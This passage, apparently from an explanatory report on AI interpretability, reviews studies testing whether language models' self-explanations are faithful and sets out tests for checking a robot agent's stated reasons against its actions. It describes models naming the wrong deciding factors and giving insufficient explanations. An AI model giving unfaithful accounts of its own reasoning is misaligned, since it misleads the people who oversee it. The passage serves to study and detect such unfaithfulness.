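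Tests that change the input have produced mixed results. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked models to name their top three factors from a fixed list. The researchers then removed individual factors, or kept one and removed the others. The models' rankings partly agreed with the measured effects, but the three factors they named were not reliably the three strongest. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their answer would change. Their edits usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models typically changed too little to affect the answer. A language model's claim that it would have gone straight in if the risk had been below 8% therefore needs checking.

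An explanation can also be true but insufficient. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) have the model generate other inputs that fit its explanation, and measure whether the explanation contains enough information to account for the output. Suppose the explanation is "I looked because I was unsure whether the corridor was blocked". This also fits situations where looking takes 5 seconds, and if the robot enters without looking in those situations, the explanation was insufficient. They found that explanations were generally insufficient and that model size made little difference. The result depends on which alternative inputs the test covers, so a low score can mean that the explanation left out something a listener would take for granted.

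*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives the strongest reply to the sceptics. In its experiments, other language models predicted how a model would answer related questions, with and without that model's explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. The improvement held with different prompts and predicting models.

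That is good evidence that self-explanations carry information about how a model decides. But it doesn't show that they name the factor that decided a particular answer, because a wrong reason can also yield good predictions, as in the example of the wet floor and the cart.

### Tests that carry over from planners

Many of the tests for planners also work on a language model, since they need only its input and its action.

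| Question | Test on a planner | Test on a language-model agent | Are activations needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence match the belief? | compare it with the stored probability | compare it with the belief in the prompt or the agent's notes | only if nobody wrote the belief down |
| Would a different belief have changed the action? | change the probability and rerun | edit the written belief and rerun many times | no |
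| Did the agent look in order to learn? | put up the curtain | change the task description so that looking reveals nothing | no |
| Did chance decide the action? | reuse the saved random numbers | repeat the choice many times, or reuse the random numbers on a private copy of the model | no |
| Did the agent compare the actions as stated? | read the action values and the rule for the final choice | edit the comparison, if the model wrote one | yes, if it wrote none |

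The last question, about process match, is the hardest. Suppose the model writes down a score for each option, where lower is better: 13.4 for looking, 16 for going straight in and 18 for the long way. It then chooses to look. An engineer can change the 13.4 to 19 and let the model continue. If it now chooses to go straight in, it was using the written comparison. If it still chooses to look, it may have recalculated the score, or it may have settled on looking before it wrote any numbers.

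If the model doesn't write out a comparison of its options, the engineer has to find one in the activations and show that changing it changes the action. The experiments on gpt-oss-20b show how difficult this is even with full access to the network. Outside investigators usually can't examine or change the activations of a model that a company offers only as an online service, so they can test what made a difference to the action but not how the model weighed its options.
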